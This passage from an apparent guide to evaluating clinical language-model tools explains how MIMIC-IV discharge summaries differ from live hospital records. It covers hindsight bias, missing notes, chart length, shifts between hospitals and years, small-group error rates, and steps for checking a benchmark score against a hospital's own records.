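Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed whole admissions day by day, including 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV. A language model split the free-text hospital course into events and gave each one a word-for-word quotation and the day it could have been known. Laboratory results kept their recorded times. If the timing of an event was uncertain, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day, so that any error would make information available too late rather than too early. They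 withheld the doctors' opinions and plans from the tested systems.

This design let the researchers judge decisions along the way as well as the final answer. On the MIMIC-IV cases, 76.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A score based only on the final diagnosis would have counted all those runs as successes.

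The replay can only release what the author of the summary thought worth mentioning. If the hospital course omits the suspected pneumonia or the antibiotics, reordering the text can't recover them. Withholding uncertain events may also make the test harder than real care, so some of the unsafe decisions may be due to missing information. The people and models that mark the decisions are also prone to hindsight. The AI judge knew the final diagnosis, so Chen and colleagues instructed it not to penalise a system for missing it before the evidence supported it.

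### Reporting an arrival-time baseline

Emergency triage records are the closest thing in MIMIC-IV to a note from hour 1. Staff wrote them before the diagnosis, so they contain no hindsight. But only about 60% of the admissions in Zhu and colleagues' test set have one, and the records contain very little information. Adding the vital signs and past history to the complaint improved the models' accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

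A test that used only triage records would therefore underestimate a tool that reads full notes in a hospital. Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information available at presentation, or reporting a score on that information next to the main score. Suppose a developer reports 40% on benchmark-style summaries and 25% on arrival information. The tool would probably score somewhere between the two on real arrival notes, if nothing else about the hospital were different.

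The second score takes little extra work, because it requires only another run of the same tool on the same patients. A buyer can't use it to determine where in the range the tool would fall, but it can reveal a tool that does well only when a doctor has already worked out which symptoms matter.

### Which tasks hindsight distorts

The timing of the summary matters only if the tool will run before the summary is written. If the tool will run afterward, the evaluation can fairly give it everything in the summary.

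| Task | When a live tool would run | Effect of hindsight on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a new patient | First hours | Large, up to 14 to 20 points in HindAudit |
| Predicting death or length of stay | Admission | Probably large, because the text may give away the outcome |
| Predicting readmission | Discharge | Small, if the summary is finished by then |
| Drafting the hospital course | Discharge | Small, though a doctor has already selected the input |
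| Assigning billing codes | After discharge | Little or none |
| Listing diagnoses and medicines from a finished summary | After discharge | Little or none |
| Answering questions about earlier stays | Any later visit | Little or none |

Coding and diagnosis may be scored against the same list of codes, but van Aken and colleagues distinguish them by what the model has to do. A coding tool extracts diseases that a doctor has already written down, whereas a prediction tool has to infer them from symptoms and history. A benchmark that asks for the diagnosis but supplies text that names it is therefore testing coding.

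Hindsight is not a problem for the five-person team as long as its tool reads finished summaries and lists their contents for a family doctor. If a customer wanted the tool to suggest diagnoses from emergency department notes, its score on the summaries would not apply to that use, and the team would need arrival notes from a hospital to test it.

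## What a live record holds that the dataset leaves out

A tool connected to a hospital's EHR can read what everyone involved in a patient's care has written before, during and after a stay. The table lists what MIMIC-IV-Note's discharge summaries and radiology reports leave out, with invented examples for the pneumonia patient.

| Missing from MIMIC-IV-Note | What it might contain about this patient |
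|---|---|
| Emergency and admission notes | The first doctor's suspicions, before the X-ray |
| Daily progress notes | The day her kidneys began to recover, and the doctors' doubts about lisinopril |
| Nursing notes | Her confusion on the second night |
| Consultation notes | A kidney specialist's advice to leave lisinopril off for two weeks |
| Outpatient notes | A change of inhaler at the lung clinic a month earlier |
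| Scanned documents and records from elsewhere | An old letter describing her reaction to penicillin |
| Telephone notes and patient messages | Her daughter's message about a rash, two days after discharge |

The MIMIC-IV tables contain some of the missing information, but they seldom include anyone's reasons. The discharge summary would probably mention a few of the facts above, but it couldn't mention the rash, which appeared after the doctor had finished writing. For a tool that lists a patient's current medications for a family doctor, records from after the stay may matter most, because a clinic could have changed a dose after discharge.

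### How long a live chart is

In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) measured how much text was already in patients' charts when they arrived at two emergency departments in Wisconsin. They counted earlier notes by doctors, nurses and other staff, including telephone notes, for 730,968 visits between 2006 and early 2023. In 2022 the median chart had 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby-Dick*. For patients later admitted to a general ward, the median chart had 541 notes and 95,411 words.

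A MIMIC-IV discharge summary has about 1,500 words, so the median chart on arrival was as long as 39 summaries. Kim and colleagues report that about 90% of MIMIC-IV patients have between one and five summaries, so most have at most about 7,500 words. Even the Wisconsin counts understate how much text a live tool would face, because they leave out laboratory and radiology reports, notes from other health systems, and everything staff wrote during the visit.

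Charts are much shorter for people who seldom see a doctor. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed all 104 million notes that the University of Pennsylvania's health system produced for adults from 2015 to 2020, and found a median of only 4,285 words per patient. That median counts each patient once, while Patterson and colleagues counted visits, which gave more weight to people who came often. Their Wisconsin figure is closer to what a hospital tool would face, since the tool will also run more often on those patients.

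Much of this text is repetition. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1% of all words were copied, slightly more than half of them from the same author's earlier notes. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of the rise may come from the method, because the collection starts in 2015 and a sentence copied from a 2014 note would have counted as new. The method also misses paraphrases. If half the words in the median Wisconsin chart were copied, the rest would still fill about 20 discharge summaries.

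Individual notes have grown longer too. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, which covers 2.7 million notes from one academic medical center, reports that the median note length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018.

### Why a summary is easier to read

The doctor who writes a discharge summary has already chosen the important facts, put them in order and settled some of the contradictions, which is much of the work a tool has to do on a live chart. Suppose ten progress notes repeat "lisinopril 20 mg daily" because each doctor copied the previous day's list, and one line in another note records that the drug was stopped. A tool reading the live chart has to give that line more weight than the ten copies, but in the summary a doctor has usually resolved the conflict already.

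Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copying can also multiply an error until nobody can correct every copy. In *VeriFact*, a paper on a program that checks text against a patient's notes, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) add that an error corrected in a newer note stays in the older ones, where a search can still retrieve it. Copies may also help, since a fact that appears in 20 places is easier to find than one that appears once.

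It is somewhat unclear how much a tool's performance drops when it has to search the record itself. The best evidence comes from *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026), a set of invented patient records inside a simulated EHR. *Synthetic Hospital* compares F1 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 in three setups: the model received the relevant chart in a single prompt, received the same chart while working as an agent (a program that acts in several steps), or worked as an agent with only a patient number and had to look up the evidence itself.

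| Task | Chart in one prompt | Agent with chart supplied | Agent searching for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the chart | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Listing the patient's diagnoses | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

On summaries, working in steps lowered the score more than searching did. On diagnoses, the agent that searched beat the model that was given everything at once, and the same happened with two other models. The scores include zeros for sessions that ended without a usable answer. These charts have only about four encounters per patient, so the results are weak evidence about searching through 541 notes. But they suggest that a hospital can't simply subtract a few points from a MIMIC-IV score to allow for a longer chart.

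### Facts the tool never had

The missing notes can also make a tool look worse than it is. The summary's author could read the kidney specialist's advice to leave lisinopril off for two weeks, and may have included it in the hospital course. A tool asked to write that section from MIMIC-IV, which lacks the specialist's note, would lose points for omitting the two weeks and gain points for guessing them because the interval is common. This scoring rewards a guess that could hurt a patient whose specialist had advised two months.

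*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) measured the problem in MIMIC-III. It treated each hospital course as the reference answer and all the earlier notes from the stay, 29 on average, as the input. A program searched those notes for the diagnoses, medicines, procedures and tests named in the hospital courses and found only 60% of them. In one hospital course, the doctor wrote that the patient received two cough medicines, one with codeine, but the closest passage in the notes mentioned only an occasional cough.

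Under a stricter test, a sentence counted as supported only if the notes contained every item it named and a language model scored its meaning as close enough to a passage in them. Only 41% of sentences passed. That figure is probably somewhat low, because 15% of the failures named nothing that was missing from the notes and failed only on closeness of meaning. MIMIC-III includes notes by intensive-care doctors and nurses, which MIMIC-IV-Note lacks, so a tool given only its radiology reports would find even less. Most MIMIC-IV tests reduce the problem by giving the tool the rest of the discharge summary, which the same doctor wrote.

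Chung and colleagues compared two hospital courses for each of 100 MIMIC-III patients, the doctor's original and one that Llama 3.1 wrote from the available notes. Three clinicians checked the 13,290 statements in these texts against the notes. The doctors' texts contained more unsupported statements, although the doctors presumably knew their patients better than the model did. They had read notes from other wards and clinics and talked to the patient and the care team. The study's PhysioNet page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), lists the ward, specialist, emergency and outpatient notes that MIMIC-III leaves out. A test that scores only support in the notes would therefore favour the model's text even if everything the doctor wrote was true.

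Clinicians also found the doctors' texts harder to judge. When the statements were single facts, the clinicians agreed on 88.5% of those from the model's texts but only 73.3% of those from the doctors'. The VeriFact program matched the clinicians' final labels for 88.8% of the model's facts. It matched 79.2% for the doctors' facts, but only when the researchers simplified the question to whether or not the notes supported the statement. Automatic checking therefore works less well on the doctors' texts, which testers most often use as reference answers.

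### Unsupported statements in MIMIC-IV's patient instructions

The closest measurement for MIMIC-IV comes from a PhysioNet dataset, *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It contains 100 sets of discharge instructions that doctors wrote for patients, each paired with the hospital course from the same summary. Two final-year medical students marked everything in the instructions that the hospital course didn't support, except general medical advice.

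They found 286 such statements, or nearly three per patient. The largest groups were 76 unsupported words, 52 unsupported conditions and 35 unsupported times. Only 15 of the 286 contradicted the hospital course. They say these statements usually aren't mistakes, because the doctor may have known something that nobody wrote down, read something elsewhere in the record, or changed the plan just before the patient left.

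The researchers acknowledge that the count is probably too high for a test that gives the tool the whole summary, because other sections would support some of the statements. The count is also rough, since the students, working separately, agreed on 1.55 of the 2.86 marks per patient and settled the rest by discussion. They reviewed only cases with short hospital courses and fairly long instructions.

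The accompanying paper, *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), shows that models can learn to make such unsupported statements. Llama 2 trained on 100 of the doctors' original summaries produced 2.60 unsupported statements per summary. When trained on the same examples with the unsupported statements removed, it produced 1.55 and left out no more key facts than before. GPT-4, given no examples, produced 0.45. Newer models may be less prone to this, but developers who train on MIMIC-IV summaries should expect the model to make up some of the kinds of details that doctors knew but the dataset doesn't record.

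A tester can repair the reference answers by removing what the input doesn't support. The students each spent 36 hours on 100 texts, so 1,000 texts would take each of them nine weeks of full-time work. The five-person team can avoid most of this work because its tool reads the whole summary.

### What the summaries themselves omit

Discharge summaries also lack some information that a family doctor would want. Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026), in *CareTransition-Audit*, turned a guide for writing discharge summaries into a checklist of 46 questions, such as whether the summary explains changes to medicines and names any tests still awaiting results. A clinician answered them for 50 MIMIC-IV summaries of patients who left hospital alive. On average, a summary contained 79.0% of the information on the checklist.

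Eleven language models answered the same questions and all averaged lower, from 54.9% to 74.2%. The best of them agreed with the clinician at a kappa of about 0.5. Models did especially badly with partial information. The clinician marked 38 of the 2,300 answers "unclear", and two of the strongest models answered most of those with a definite yes or no, often in opposite directions. Four of the 38 concerned plans for restarting a medicine, which the pneumonia patient's family doctor needs to know about for lisinopril.

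The 79.0% comes from one clinician's reading of 50 summaries, and redaction may have lowered it, since two questions concern the patient's social circumstances. Still, it is an upper limit on what a tool can get from a summary alone. In a hospital, a tool could look for the restart plan in the progress notes. On MIMIC-IV, the right answer is that the summary doesn't give the plan, as with the redacted stop date for vancomycin.

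### What a fixed file cannot test

A live record changes while the tool is working. A tool might read the medicine list at 9:00 and file its draft at 9:10, after a pharmacist stopped the levofloxacin at 9:05. The draft would be wrong even if the tool had copied the list correctly. The developer has to decide whether the tool should check the record again before filing, and a test on the MIMIC-IV summaries can't show whether it does.

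MIMIC-IV also leaves out access permissions, and every approved user can open every file. Hospitals restrict who can open certain notes, such as those from psychiatry, and a receptionist's account shows less than a doctor's. A tool that uses a restricted note to answer a receptionist's question breaks those rules, even if its answer is accurate.

If a tool can write orders, a tester has to check what it did to the record. A correct explanation of why a patient needs potassium is no use if the tool then orders it for the wrong patient, or orders it twice. *PhysicianBench* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that supply a data extract from those that provide a working EHR and check its state after the tool has acted.

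Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after too many false ones. A tester can count a model's false warnings on a static dataset like MIMIC-IV, but can't measure how many a doctor would read before ignoring the true ones too. In the CareTransition-Audit test, the clinician judged that 40% to 67% of the gaps reported were not gaps, depending on the model. Dasula and colleagues think such errors could add to alert fatigue.

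Doctors' reactions can also change the value of an accurate tool. One doctor may sign a fluent draft without noticing that it restarts lisinopril, while another may rewrite every draft and save no time. Measuring these effects requires clinicians to use the tool, so even a silent evaluation misses them.

### Other stand-ins and what they cost

Several other research datasets supply some of what MIMIC-IV lacks.

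| Dataset | Patients | Contents | Working EHR | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Over 40,000 | Intensive-care notes and tables, 2001–2012 | No | Approved users |
| EHRSHOT | 6,739 | Coded data from Stanford, no notes | No | Approved users |
| MedAgentBench | 100 | Test results, vital signs, diagnoses and orders from Stanford | Yes | Open |
| Synthetic Hospital | 1,268 | Invented notes and results | Yes | Open |

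MIMIC-III is the easiest replacement for a team that needs progress and nursing notes, but its patients were all in intensive care and its notes are older. Test builders may also trim the notes. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates and had models write discharge summaries for elderly patients in MIMIC-III from only the last 24 or 48 hours of the stay. The 48-hour input averaged 1,940 tokens, while the median Wisconsin chart had about 98,000. A developer testing how a tool handles repetition should leave the duplicates in.

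MedAlign, a dataset from another hospital, contains instructions that clinicians wrote for a model to carry out on real patients' long-term records. These records are closer to a live chart than a single summary is, but access requires approval, and the answers depend on what clinicians documented.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can use a record system. It has 300 clinician-written tasks in ten categories and over 700,000 data entries. The agent sends requests in FHIR, a standard format that hospital systems use to exchange data. To replace potassium, for example, it has to find the latest potassium result, work out the dose and submit an order in the correct form. The agent's score depends on the state of the database afterwards, according to *ClinEnv* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind.

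MedAgentBench has 100 patients and ten kinds of task, which is enough to show that an agent can place an order but not to estimate the rate of rare mistakes reliably. It doesn't test whether an agent can read clinical notes, because its patient profiles consist of coded data. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes a second version of MedAgentBench with a new prompt, a calculator and a memory that stores instructions after each failure. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

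Synthetic Hospital has notes, a simulated EHR with different permissions for different roles, and answers that don't depend on a doctor's documentation. Park and colleagues extracted diagnoses and findings from practice questions for medical licensing exams and combined related questions into patients with several visits. A language model then wrote parts of the records to connect the visits. The researchers know what each patient has because they chose the diagnoses before that step. The best of ten models scored 0.73 on listing diagnoses, about the same as the average of seven physicians, though the best physician scored 0.89.

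To check realism, the researchers asked ten physicians to tell five of these synthetic records from five real MIMIC-IV ones. The physicians were right 53% of the time (confidence interval 43% to 63%). The physicians had to judge on content, because the researchers had put the real records into the same format and removed sections that appeared in only one set. But the synthetic records contain no deliberate contradictions, missing data or documentation errors, which cause much of the difficulty of a live chart. Their mix of diseases also follows the exam questions, so it won't match any hospital's patients.

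Because the patients are invented, a developer can send these records to any AI service without PhysioNet's approval. A hospital researcher could use them to compare the vendors' hosted tools that can't lawfully process MIMIC-IV and see which ones place orders correctly and respect permissions. If the five-person team later connects its tool to an EHR, it could run the same tests and keep the MIMIC-IV summaries for measuring how well the tool reads what doctors really write.

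## One Boston hospital in past years

Doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess wrote all the MIMIC-IV summaries between 2008 and 2019. The five-person team's customers will be other hospitals, some years later. Statisticians use "shift" to mean a difference between the data a tool is tested on and the data it processes in use. The patients, the way doctors write and the medicine itself can all shift, and each shift can raise or lower a score.

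### Who is in the data

MIMIC-IV includes only adults who needed emergency or intensive care at some point. Johnson and colleagues also left out some people for extra protection and don't describe them. In version 2.2, the release that matches the notes, 180,733 patients had at least one admission. The mean age at admission was 58.8, women accounted for 52.2% of admissions, and Medicare paid for 37.2%. The average stay lasted 4.5 days, and 2.1% of admissions ended in death.

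Most of these figures resemble national ones. Across all US hospital stays, roughly 2% end in death, the average stay lasts between four and five days, and Medicare pays for about two in five. The resemblance is partly coincidental, because MIMIC-IV has no newborns, who are numerous in national counts and seldom die, and it includes short observation stays that national inpatient figures leave out.

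Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for 9.6% of the Boston admissions, compared with more than a fifth nationally. Births explain some of the gap, because Medicaid pays for about four in ten of them. The insurance categories may also explain some of it, because 53.2% of admissions were listed as "Other" in version 2.2. Johnson and colleagues expanded the categories in version 3.0 to match the National Inpatient Sample, a federal sample of hospital stays, so researchers can now make a closer comparison.

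The intensive-care patients are a little sicker than those elsewhere. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* compares them with 5,000 patients from eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Boston patients were slightly older (65.0 years against 63.2), died more often (10.9% against 9.2%) and more often had a prolonged stay (32.0% against 25.6%). One would expect this of an academic hospital that takes difficult cases from smaller ones.

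MIMIC-IV's inclusion rules exclude children. They also leave few healthy women giving birth and few people having planned operations, although childbirth is one of the most common reasons for a hospital stay in the US. The data include no records from small rural hospitals, psychiatric hospitals, nursing homes or other countries.

### Different patients

In Arizona, a doctor treating pneumonia has to consider valley fever, a fungal infection caught from desert soil and rare in Boston. A hospital near the Mexican border may admit people who take metamizole, a painkiller that US pharmacies don't sell and that a relative may describe in Spanish. Testing a tool on the Boston summaries would seldom show whether it recognises the infection or the drug.

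Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, show how much the mix of illnesses can differ. They marked 200 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and 180 admission notes from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 29 conditions.

| Condition | MIMIC-IV | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 42.5% | 19.4% |
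| Deficiency anaemia | 41.0% | 7.8% |
| Peptic ulcer disease | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Solid tumour that has not spread | 16.0% | 38.9% |
| Psychoses | 9.5% | 0% |
| HIV infection | 0.5% | 6.1% |

Some of these differences come from the notes and how they were marked, not from the patients. One person marked the Boston notes and another marked the NIH notes. Discharge summaries can also include problems that arise during the stay, which admission notes can't. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Boston patients had peptic ulcers, and the person marking those notes may have applied that category too broadly.

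The mix of illnesses can change a tool's score even if the tool is equally good at each illness in both places. Suppose a tool finds 90% of solid tumours and 60% of deficiency anaemias. The Boston sample has 32 of these tumours and 82 of these anaemias, so the tool would find 68% of all the cases. The NIH sample has 70 and 14, so it would find 85%. Real tools also vary between conditions. In this study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models averaged an F1 of 93% for high blood pressure and 77% for drug abuse. The five-person team should therefore publish error rates for each common diagnosis, which a hospital can then reweight for its own patients.

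### Different ways of writing

Until at least 2022 the data came from an EHR that Beth Israel Deaconess had built itself, and the notes follow the hospital's own headings and writing habits. If the team's tool finds medicines by looking for the heading "Discharge Medications", it may fail at a hospital whose template sorts them under "Start", "Change" and "Stop". Ambiguous abbreviations are a subtler problem. RA means room air in "94% RA" but can mean rheumatoid arthritis elsewhere in a note, and doctors differ in how much context they give.

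Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, measured how a change of hospital affects software that reads notes. They had models mark every medical problem, test, drug and other treatment in a text. In one experiment, they trained two models on only 25 notes from MIMIC-III, then tested both on notes from four sources. One model was a version of Llama, a general language model, and the other was BERT, an older and much smaller type.

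| Test notes | Llama (F1) | BERT (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| Sample medical transcripts | 0.808 | 0.804 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess and another Boston-area health system | 0.793 | 0.783 |
| UT Physicians, Texas | 0.761 | 0.661 |

BERT's score fell nearly 16 points on the Texas notes, and Llama's fell six. BERT scored 0.921 on the Texas notes after training on a larger collection that included 1,292 notes from the same practice, so they are not unusually hard. BERT probably also had an advantage on the Boston notes, since its developers had pretrained this version on clinical text from MIMIC-III. The experiment used only 25 training notes, so it exaggerates the drop that a carefully built product would have, and both models are now old.

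Scores based on shared words can exaggerate the effect of local style. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on recordings of brain activity. When the model was trained at one site and tested at another, it scored 0.359 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, compared with 0.557 for a model trained at the second site. The gap was smaller on BERTScore, which compares meanings, at 0.802 against 0.870. The transferred model kept most of the content but not the second site's way of setting out a report. A tool trained on MIMIC-IV to draft hospital courses would probably lose ROUGE points in the same way at any hospital but Beth Israel Deaconess, though doctors there might still find its drafts acceptable.

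### Later years

No MIMIC-IV summary mentions COVID-19 or Paxlovid, a drug for treating it. A heart-failure patient's medicines today may include dapagliflozin, which US regulators approved for that use only in 2020. US guidelines also lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017, so a reading of 134/84 counts as high in a 2018 summary but not in one from 2012. The coding system changed during the period too, in 2015.

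Changes over time can substantially reduce a trained model's performance. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, converted all ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 and trained a model on the earliest summaries to predict the 50 most common codes. Its micro-F1 was 59.3% on other summaries from those years and 52.9% on summaries from 2017–2019. A model trained on summaries from 2017–2019 scored 76.7% on summaries from that period.

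The later summaries were evidently not harder, so the early model had learned something out of date. Much of that was probably the codes, since the early model learned from converted codes and the later one from codes that hospital coders had assigned directly in ICD-10. The gap is 24 points in micro-F1 but 15 in F1 averaged over summaries (47.4% against 62.1%). Without using any codes from the later years, Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by rewriting old training summaries with medical synonyms, which raised micro-F1 to 64.0%.

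A language model that follows instructions and has not been trained on MIMIC has no outdated codes to unlearn, but time may affect its score in another way. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models trained on general text from different years. Their errors grew with the gap between the training year and the test year, and grew faster when the test text was the later of the two. If clinical notes behave like general text, scores on MIMIC-IV overstate how well current models will handle future notes. Developers trained these models on text from well after 2019, so the MIMIC-IV summaries are older than the models' latest training text, while the notes a customer's doctors write next year will be newer.

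Some of those notes will be partly written by AI. In April 2025, researchers at a Dutch academic hospital tested a tool inside its EHR that writes discharge summaries. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 AI summaries with the doctors' own without knowing which was which. They found the AI summaries more concise but less complete, and about equally correct. Both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a doctor wrote it and 85.3% when the AI did. Software that reads AI summaries will more often encounter missing information, and MIMIC-IV can't show how well the software handles this because its summaries predate these tools. Hospitals differ in how much they use the tools, so the team should ask each customer about its use.

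### Models that read measurements

Most evidence on moving models between hospitals concerns software that predicts an outcome from laboratory results and vital signs. Scores often fall at the new hospital, but not always. The table gives AUROCs.

| Prediction | Where developed | Score there | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after 48 hours in intensive care | MIMIC-IV | 0.878 | 0.809 in 205 eICU hospitals |
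| Death in sepsis with heart injury | MIMIC-IV | 0.751 | 0.924 in eICU, 0.703 in a Chinese cohort |
| Deterioration or death in pneumonia | Another health system | 0.713 | 0.689 in MIMIC-IV |

The study in the first row has the strongest design. Uddin and colleagues developed their model on stays from 2008 to 2016, then tested it without retraining on later years and on 54,696 eICU stays. Performance held up over time, with an AUROC of 0.900 for 2017–2019 and 0.896 for 2020–2022, even though patients in the pandemic years stayed longer and died more often. The AUROC was about 0.07 lower on the eICU stays, which came from other hospitals.

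Part of that loss came from differences in what hospitals record. Nearly every Boston patient had a score for level of consciousness, but only 65% of the eICU patients did. The model's AUROC was 0.852 for eICU patients with the score and 0.775 for those without it. These groups differ in other ways too, so the missing score may not explain the whole gap.

The sepsis model in *Interpretable gradient boosting machine model for predicting in-hospital mortality* oddly did far better on eICU than on the data used to develop it. Its developers attribute this to more complete data and a higher death rate in eICU (25.5% against 13.1%). The second explanation is weak because a higher death rate doesn't by itself raise AUROC. A different mix of patients is more likely. The Chinese result is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.573 to 0.841. The pneumonia model in *Early Machine Learning-Based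 Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* performed almost as well on MIMIC-IV as on its original data, and it caught slightly more of the patients who deteriorated (75.4% against 72.3%).

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a model with a high AUROC can still give wrong probabilities. At the eICU hospitals, Uddin and colleagues' model had a calibration slope of 0.72, where 1 is ideal, so its predictions were too extreme. With that slope and no other error, a predicted risk of 5% would mean a true risk of about 11%, and a predicted 80% about 73%. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to watch closely would miss some at-risk patients whom the model had rated as safe.

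*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system whose alert threshold failed outright when carried from one group of patients to another, although the model's ranking and calibration held. Both groups came from MIMIC-IV, so the threshold failed even within one hospital.

A lower score at a new hospital doesn't prove that moving the program caused the drop. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) tested a program that was built to find cases of self-harm in one hospital's triage notes and then applied at two others. Its AUPRC, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, was 0.887 at the original hospital and 0.816 at the lower-scoring of the other two. Training the last stage of the program on that site's own notes raised the score to only 0.824. The notes or the patients there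 were harder for both versions, and moving the program lowered the score by only 0.008.

### Whether rankings transfer

A hospital choosing between tools may care more about how they rank than about their exact scores, and large differences tend to hold at a new hospital. *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (2024) reports that methods for predicting complications from notes ranked in the same order at one hospital and on MIMIC-III. Pretrained language models beat older methods by up to 30 points of AUROC on MIMIC-III. The best way of training them beat the next best by at most 1.4 points, a margin that could easily disappear at another hospital.

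Mukherjee and colleagues tested 46 language models, none trained for the task. Among the downloadable models, larger and newer ones generally had higher F1, even after the researchers adjusted for each note's hospital. The best of these, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 72.5%, level with the Claude and GPT models of 2023 and 2024. Because the researchers pooled the two hospitals for this ranking, it is evidence of broad trends but not of differences between closely ranked models.

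Ties between models are much less reliable. Llama and BERT tied on MIMIC-III but were ten points apart in Texas. Uddin and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was only 0.010 behind their model on the most recent Boston patients but 0.080 behind at the eICU hospitals. In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), an established coding model matched a small classifier built on a language model when both used MIMIC-IV, but fell well behind when the researchers retrained both on MIMIC-III. Both databases come from the same hospital, but the MIMIC-III sample had only 13,137 admissions, so the gap may reflect a shortage of training data as well as the change of years.

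No one type of model always transfers better to data from other hospitals. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports that neural networks kept an AUROC of about 0.96 on MIMIC-IV, while XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.686. But Uddin and colleagues found that a model from the same family as XGBoost slightly outperformed their neural network everywhere they tested it.

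Models can also rank differently depending on the kind of text they are tested on. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built questions about medicines and procedures from 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions. MedGemma 4B, a model with extra medical training, averaged 17% better than its general counterpart on medical exams and similar tests, but 27% worse on these questions. The researchers drew 250 admissions from each of four periods to test models across changes in practice, but they report only combined scores, so readers can't tell whether any model did worse on the later cases.

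For the five-person team, a ten-point lead over a rival on MIMIC-IV probably indicates an advantage at another hospital, but a two-point lead doesn't. A tool trained on MIMIC needs a larger lead, because part of its score comes from familiarity with the Boston hospital's records.

### Small groups and unreliable labels

A buyer may ask whether the tool works equally well for patients who don't speak English. Before version 3.0, the language field in MIMIC-IV had a question mark for every such patient. It now records the language, which a researcher can add to the older summaries by matching the hadm_id. It still doesn't show whether an interpreter was present when the doctor took the history, which may have affected the note more than the language itself.

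Race is harder to analyze because staff record it at each admission, so one patient can have different entries for different stays. Sometimes they record only that it is unknown or that the patient declined to answer. The categories also vary in detail, and researchers who merge them differently will get different results.

Error rates for small groups are imprecise even when the labels are right. If 40 of the team's thousand summaries belong to Portuguese speakers and the tool makes a serious error in two, the rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 17%. To have a good chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one, the team needs about 435 summaries in each group. A random thousand won't contain that many for most languages, so the team would have to select summaries by language. It should also decide beforehand which groups to compare, because with 20 comparisons and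 no real differences, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

Mukherjee and colleagues' results by condition show the same difficulty. The Claude and GPT models had a perfect F1 for HIV, but only 12 patients had the condition, 11 of them at the NIH. For drug abuse, with nine patients, Claude's interval ran from 52% to 90%.

Adding other datasets changes which patients are in the groups being compared. A test that needs chest X-rays or triage records can use only people who came through the emergency department. If one group uses the emergency department for routine illness and another arrives only when very sick, a gap in the tool's accuracy between the groups may come from how sick the patients were.

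Because the social history has been removed, a tester can't reliably find patients who are homeless, live alone or have trouble reading, and a wrong medicine list could be especially harmful to them. Insurance is the nearest substitute for income in the tables, but it is a weak one because Medicare covers nearly all older Americans, whatever their income.

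## Checking a MIMIC-IV result against live records

Suppose the five-person team's tool produces a fully correct list of diagnoses and medicines for 90% of a thousand MIMIC-IV summaries, and a hospital is considering buying it. The hospital can check that figure in four steps, each closer to routine use and more expensive than the last.

| Step | Differences from live records it removes | What it still can't show | Main cost |
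|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective sample of the hospital's own records | Other hospital, past years, missing notes, earlier exposure of the model. Redaction and hindsight only if the hospital supplies original text from the right hour | Whether the tool copes with a changing record, and what doctors do with its output | Permission and clinicians' reading time |
| Silent evaluation | All of the above, plus the fixed file | What doctors do with its output | Connecting the tool to the EHR |
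| Supervised pilot | Also the absence of users | Whether the same doctors would have done as well without it | Doctors' time and some risk to patients |
| Controlled trial | None further, but it adds a comparison group | Rare harms and results at other hospitals | Hundreds of patients and many months |

### A sample of the hospital's own records

For a retrospective sample, the hospital runs the tool on its own old records. The patients, headings and abbreviations match those in the live records, and the text is very unlikely to be in the model's training data. The hospital should draw the sample at random from recent discharges, because doctors who pick cases by hand tend to remember the unusual or tidy ones.

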